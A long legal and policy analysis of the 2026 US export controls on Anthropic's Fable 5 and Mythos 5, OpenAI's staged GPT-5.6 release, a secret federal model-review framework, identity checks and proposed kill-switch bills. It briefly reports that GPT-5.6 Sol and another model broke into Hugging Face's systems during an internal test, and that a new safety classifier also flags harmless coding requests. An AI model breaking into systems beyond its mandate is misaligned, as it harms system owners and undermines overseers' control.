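*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

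In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official complained that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company replied that there was no retreat, that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source also said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

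That request may explain much of the conflict. Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes while still offering to fix it, and officials who thought the danger was urgent would have seen this as a refusal to act.

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not describe the technical evidence, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

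Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report: identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could use one of them. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models Anthropic named, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. If this is right, blocking Fable 5 did not stop Chinese intelligence from doing anything shown in the report, because it could use a Chinese model instead.

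Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and its test covered only the examples in the report. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. That would be a more serious problem, since the weaker models could not have matched those abilities. But the government has published no evidence for the claim, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities.

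Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's view of the danger had gained some support inside the government.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, carried out such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, the center's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency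 ban, though it was reported by Anthropic and is not a published finding.

About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Bracy reports that they called Anthropic's models "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good", and said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Removing the models therefore hurt the people who repair software more than the people who attack it. Their argument was based on the general abilities of rival models, so it did not settle what Amazon had found.

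Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. But within two weeks OpenAI had limited the release of its new model at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

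Amazon's role is awkward whatever the motive, because it sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's. The government therefore acted on a private report from a partial competitor. Rasser objects that no independent party had publicly validated the report before the two models went offline worldwide.

### Who lost access

Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them could switch back to an older Claude model the same evening. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have built much around it.

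Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, says it was one of them. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company told a court that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" and that losing the model was making its business less viable.

The loss mattered more to organisations that used the models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the removal stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals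 had been piloting it. The hospital pilots can't have got far in three days, but they would still have had to stop.

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped build. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. He also argued that American AI companies would, in the longer run, struggle to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

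Allied organisations were worse off than American ones after the partial release of 26 June. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French power company could not give its own staff access to the model. When Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of Glasswing's American and foreign members.

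### The legal basis

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreigners. BIS normally publishes a list of the items it controls. It can act faster and more privately by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for the exports named in it.

BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, restricting foreign companies and everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits an order this broad well.

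The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.22), lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A Canadian programmer does not obviously pose that risk. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in Toronto, and that a provider unable to check nationality can't stop it. That was a weakness in Anthropic's controls, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service of military value. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports finding no precedent for using section 744.22 to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

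Lutnick also relied on 50 USC 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other available models had the same capability.

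Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said is-informed letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but much weaker for section 4817, if the four members read that section correctly.

### Whether using a model is an export

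Even a properly issued control would apply only to exports. When a user in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, she receives text and the model stays on its servers. To apply its control, Commerce had to treat this exchange as an export of the model.

The regulations do not require an item to cross a border. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. But the company has to "release" the technology to the engineer. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, each of which would affect different people:

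| What Commerce controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Foreign employees who can reach the weights, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreigners who obtain those answers | The letter named two models and did not specify any kind of answer |
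| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long said that remote use of software was not an export |

Lutnick's letter seems to have depended on the broadest reading, that any use of the model is an export. That reading is also the hardest to defend. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the source code or underlying technology. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

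In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Fable 5, whose users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this use of the model as a release of its technology.

Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. If a foreign company can reproduce much of a model from its answers, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

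Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the models to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet under the regulations, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it could justify limits on suspicious bulk use but is a poor reason to stop one person in Lyon from asking about a contract.

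The theory that dangerous answers are exports is stronger. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. An answer would clearly count as released, since the user receives it. But Commerce would have to specify which answers it meant and which controlled items they helped to develop. To justify blocking every answer, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the evidence on that is disputed.

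An earlier public rule from the Commerce Department on AI models did not cover their ordinary use. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 the same administration claimed a power over Anthropic's users that the rule had not included.

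In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's opinions are better evidence, because they show how the bureau understood its powers before it wanted to use them against Anthropic.

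In November, Commerce issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). It covers the use of computing hardware, not questions put to a model. The rule is public, so companies can prepare for it.

### Free speech and the Legion lawsuit

Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the model, and it asked the court to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, so Legion's most promising argument was that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

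Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential part of the case. The 2018 act does not mention AI models, and the power to withdraw one from hundreds of millions of people is plausibly important enough for the doctrine to apply. The government could answer that Congress deliberately gave it broad authority over new technologies because nobody can list them in advance.

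The company also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict such materials, a rule that protects trade in books, films and news even with countries under sanctions. But Lutnick did not use those powers, and the export control act has no equivalent exemption for them.

The export regulations exempt published software, but the exemption seems a poor fit for Fable 5 because Anthropic let the public use the model while keeping the model itself secret. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have tried to rely on the exemption because Fable 5 was so widely available.

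The order is also open to objection under the First Amendment, which protects a right to receive information as well as to speak. A similar question arose after the government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it acknowledged that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does. Commerce could make the same argument about a model that helps people break into computers. A ban on all of Fable 5's answers, including those about poetry or tax, would be harder to defend than a ban on help with hacking.

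Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but an American company such as Legion can. The government could still argue that the letter didn't stop Legion's American staff from using Fable 5, and that they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. Legion has a stronger argument about its Canadian developers, since the order applied to them directly.

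The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they were lawful. Judges usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the challenged order, though they can let it proceed if the government seems likely to issue the order again. Nayara Energy's lawsuit against Microsoft had ended similarly, with service restored and the legal question undecided. Commerce therefore still has the power it claimed over Anthropic's users, at least until someone challenges it again.

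### Whether the order was a "kill switch" against Europe

European politicians had worried for years that Washington might cut off their access to technology, and many thought the order had done so. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who had challenged the EU's data agreement with the United States, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate on the right, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be unplugged overnight. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The European Commission said the order further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

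Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees that Washington was aiming at Europe. He points out that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. They then needed a legal power they could use within hours, and export control was the only obvious one. Because export controls apply to foreigners, the order did too.

His survey of the alternatives supports this. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency whose source is substantially foreign, and they exempt informational materials. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug.

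He still thinks nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the models. The order covered a British engineer protecting a hospital network but not a criminal with an American passport. *The New York Times* quoted a former American official who called it "absurd" to restrict Canadians when US policy allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Christakis is persuasive about the motive, but this gives allies limited reassurance. Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users that evening. If it had been able to, the same letter would have cut off Europeans and left Americans with Fable 5, whatever Lutnick intended. When officials began choosing who could regain access, they started with American organisations.

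A provider that can check users' nationality could comply with the next such order without shutting down in the United States. The government would then face less opposition, because American customers would have no reason to complain. Providers and their customers now have a motive to build these checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

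### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting the controls, so Anthropic had to negotiate. It sent technical staff to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei kept his distance, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had helped reduce friction.

The terms appear in a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s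 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

The government had thus obtained information about a model's users by using its power to exclude people from the model. Farrell and Newman treat the chokepoint and panopticon effects as separate kinds of leverage, but Commerce used the first to gain some of the second. It needed no subpoena or surveillance directive because Anthropic agreed to report what its own monitoring found.

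Anthropic had already made that monitoring more thorough by keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, even for business customers with zero-retention contracts. It said the rule carried "real costs for us with customers" but helped it study and stop attempts to get past the safeguards. The government did not impose the rule. Once Fable 5 was back in use, the rule gave Anthropic up to a month of conversations to search for the malicious activity it had promised to report. Since September, Anthropic has again allowed some businesses zero retention, which leaves it much less to search.

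The scope of the reporting promise depends on what counts as malicious activity, which the published summary of the terms does not define. Anthropic described its commitment more narrowly, saying it would notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. A company can describe a pattern without naming anyone, but neither the summary nor Anthropic's description rules out a report on one suspicious customer, which would be much more intrusive.

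The promise does not override the Stored Communications Act. Anthropic can tell officials how an attack worked, but it generally can't voluntarily give them a customer's prompts without an emergency or another legal exception.

The settlement may also weaken Anthropic's claim to be a private searcher. Anthropic has always had its own reasons to look for hackers, but now the government also expects the results and can shut the models down again if Anthropic stops providing them. A defendant could compare this to the railway drug tests in *Skinner*. The argument would do little for foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect.

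The talks also changed Fable 5 for all its users. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 may therefore pass a programmer's ordinary question to a weaker model.

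The order also put pressure on companies that had received no letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next AI developer cooperate with the government, given that President Trump's June executive order on new models was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

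## Government approval of customers: GPT-5.6 and the federal review of new models

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations at the White House's request, even though it had received no export control letter in June 2026. Unlike a sanctions list, which identifies customers a company must refuse, this list identified those allowed access, and everyone else had to wait.

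### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. That draft reportedly gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release, according to TechTarget, while the final order allows up to 30 days.

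The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold on classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it before the public.

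In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that followed every step would give the government up to 30 days, then release the model to the chosen partners, and only then to everyone. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

The order also says that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot cite the order as their authority to require a licence, but they keep the powers other laws give them, and Commerce used one of those against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the reviewers treated it unfairly cannot sue under it.

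The federal government was already testing unreleased models before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The order added a central role for the NSA and let officials help choose customers.

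Early access to a model gives agencies time to find out how it could help attackers, and to repair government systems first. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that hackers may target the government for the sensitive details it holds about the models.

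### OpenAI's list of customers

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials were concerned because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

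Two days later OpenAI opened a limited preview. Bloomberg reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names to the government, which responded with feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean no more than notifying officials.

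The government therefore learned without a subpoena who OpenAI's first customers were. The Stored Communications Act allows this if the customers consent, and companies eager for early access would presumably have consented.

OpenAI complied but objected that such an arrangement should not become the "long-term default", as Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported. The company called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks. It said the model had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own safety rules. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government published no evidence of its own.

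The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official seems right about the law, since no published rule obliged OpenAI to wait. But the statement is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish to see the model approved, or with OpenAI submitting customers' names for feedback.

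OpenAI also knew what could happen if it refused, because Commerce had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline two weeks earlier. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review. But fear was probably not OpenAI's only reason for cooperating, since Axios' source said the company was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

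The review did not address an important risk, because vetting customers does not limit what a model does inside the company that built it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. On 4 August officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS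 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Public information about the federal review framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the developer's employees may face limits on using it.

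Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which could help smaller developers by sparing them some hurdles. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that officials did not brief may have to decide whether to join a process whose rules they have not read.

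The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 29 September, six companies signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties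 and does not require companies to publish audit results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves". The reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves, but not how officials choose early customers.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already called the government's use of existing powers "backdoor licensing". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also sees an informal system without consistent rules.

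A licence permits something that would otherwise be illegal. Releasing a model without federal review is legal, so the review is not a licence. As far as is publicly known, the government has not permanently blocked any model that went through the review. GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two weeks.

But the critics are right about how the system works for the most capable models. A developer can refuse the review, but it cannot know whether an export control letter will follow. If officials ask it to wait, there is no published test for it to pass and no deadline for their decision. A licensing law would normally set both, and would require officials to put a refusal in writing so that the company could challenge it. OpenAI's competitors could not tell whether officials would treat them more or less strictly than they had treated OpenAI.

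Potential customers had even less protection. Suppose two companies sell security software to hospitals, and only one is on the list. The other goes two weeks without the best available tool and cannot appeal, because the White House says it made no decision. Two weeks is a modest loss, but the order would not prevent a later preview from lasting six months.

The government has reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But that doesn't explain why the public can't see who makes the decisions, how long they may take or how a company can object. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

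### Identity checks

Officials could consider 20 organisations by name. But to approve or exclude people among hundreds of millions of users, a provider would need know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before or during service.

The Commerce Department proposed such checks in January 2024 for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. To establish which customers were foreign, they would also have had to ask Americans for information. The proposal covered customers who run their own software on rented machines, so it would not ordinarily have applied to someone using ChatGPT.

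Commerce had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. The rule was based on two executive orders. Trump revoked one of them, Biden's 2023 order on AI, on his first day back in office. Trump had signed the other in January 2021, so the rule kept part of its legal basis, but it appears never to have taken effect.

On 22 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to check some consumers itself by asking for government identity documents and, in some cases, a selfie. Its stated reasons included preventing abuse and meeting legal obligations. A contractor, Persona, holds the documents and photographs, but Anthropic can see them when a user appeals. Anthropic said it would not train models on them. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had also changed its privacy policy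 to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the export control order.

With reliable records of users' nationality, the government could spare Americans in another shutdown like Fable 5's. It could also exclude only users from a few hostile countries, or let a vetted hospital in Lyon keep a model that Commerce had withdrawn from other foreigners. Identity checks would also help with ordinary misuse by making it harder for banned users to return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

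They would still leave gaps. An American driving licence generally doesn't prove citizenship, and export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so the provider would need a passport or immigration papers. For API traffic, the provider would usually verify only the business that holds the account. A foreign intelligence service could also pay an American to open an account.

Identity checks reduce the privacy of everyone the provider checks, including people the government has no interest in. A user who signed up under an invented name would have to provide a real name and a photograph. An official who obtained that record could connect the name to years of prompts, if the provider still had them. The Stored Communications Act gives some protection, but it covers customers of communication and computing services. A court might decide that an identity-checking contractor provides neither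 kind of service, and a subpoena could then be enough to get the documents.

Criminals also want these records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. A provider could reduce the danger by having the contractor confirm a user's nationality, keep only that answer and delete the document. This would leave less data to steal or subpoena, though the government could still order a ban by nationality.

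### Bills to put the power into law

Several members of Congress want to replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. Three proposals would let the federal government stop a model:

| | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | About 45 days provisionally; final orders up to 90 days, renewable |
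| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | The model takes a risky action its developer did not intend | During specified incidents |
| AEGIS draft | A federal court in Washington | The model is on the verge of causing mass harm | 45 days at first |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and require the largest developers to undergo assessments by licensed outside organisations. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, says the commerce secretary's emergency orders could cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. The orders could therefore apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing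 models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

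The origin of the AEGIS draft is less clear. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, that spread online in October. A LinkedIn post citing Politico Pro attributed it to Anthropic, but the document doesn't mention the company and has no sponsor in Congress. Some of its penalties are still blank. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would regulate the most powerful models, outside evaluators would grade them every 180 days, and courts could suspend them.

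All three set a higher bar than Lutnick did in June, when he cited an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. The Kill Switch Act has the narrowest trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario", as quoted in Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Fable 5 would not have met that test, because the alarm was about people misusing it. Commerce might have tried to show an imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic could have replied that weaker models had found the same software flaws.

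The 45-day limits would have made no difference in either June case, because Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13. A time limit is still useful because it forces the government to justify a long suspension. The FRONTIER Act's final orders weaken this protection, since the secretary could keep renewing them.

The proposals differ most on when a judge gets involved. Under the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts, an official would act first, and the company could presumably sue afterwards under the general law on federal agencies. Even this would improve on export controls, which Congress exempted from that law. Under the AEGIS draft, the model could keep running until the government persuaded a court to suspend it.

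American judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and those normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. A similar emergency order could cover the first days, until the court heard both sides. This would address an objection officials may raise, that a court is too slow when attackers are already using a model.

A court is also the best of these protections against favouritism. The officials named in the other two bills all serve the same president, so requiring them to consult each other would be a weak check on a political grudge. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin could see that officials had written their main justification after announcing the punishment. A judge considering a suspension could ask why the government wanted to stop one company's model and leave a comparable one alone. But judges often defer to national security claims, as the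 appeals court in Washington did in the same dispute. And if Anthropic did write the AEGIS draft, Congress should check whether the draft's thresholds suit Anthropic better than its competitors.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give the government information but no power to stop a model. Developers would have seven days to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and Commerce would have 48 hours to pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also requires reports of incidents, which Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.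 A customer's use of a model for ordinary fraud would not count. The definition covers much less than Anthropic's promise to Lutnick to report "any malicious activity", and a company could usually report an incident without naming a user.

The government could repeat what it did with GPT-5.6 even if none of these bills passes. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current session. The FRONTIER Act could even make selective release easier, because it would let the secretary limit a model's deployment instead of suspending it, and the secretary might do so by approving only some customers. To prevent favouritism, Congress would have to require published criteria for choosing early customers and give those left out a way to apply.

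## China: state access to hosted models and exclusion from American ones

The White House has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, but China published its rules for public AI services in July 2023. Providers must register their services, keep banned political content out of answers, and report users who break the law. Other laws require companies to help the police and intelligence services. American providers refuse Chinese customers, and the Chinese government has approved no American model for public use.

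### The duty to help the intelligence services

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help, and Article 16 lets officers with the required papers examine or take files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 41 of the revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires internet service providers, among other companies, to help investigators.

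The intelligence law also sets limits. Officers must respect human rights and may not exceed their powers or leak personal information. Technical surveillance needs "strict approval procedures", and people can complain about abuse. But the law doesn't specify who gives approval or on what evidence, and it gives companies no way to contest a demand before complying. It also doesn't name the intelligence services, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.

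Lawyers disagree about what the Chinese state can make a company do. In 2018, lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei told American regulators that Chinese law could not force it to plant spying devices in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the law's wording mattered little because the Chinese state faces no effective legal restraint when it pressures a company.

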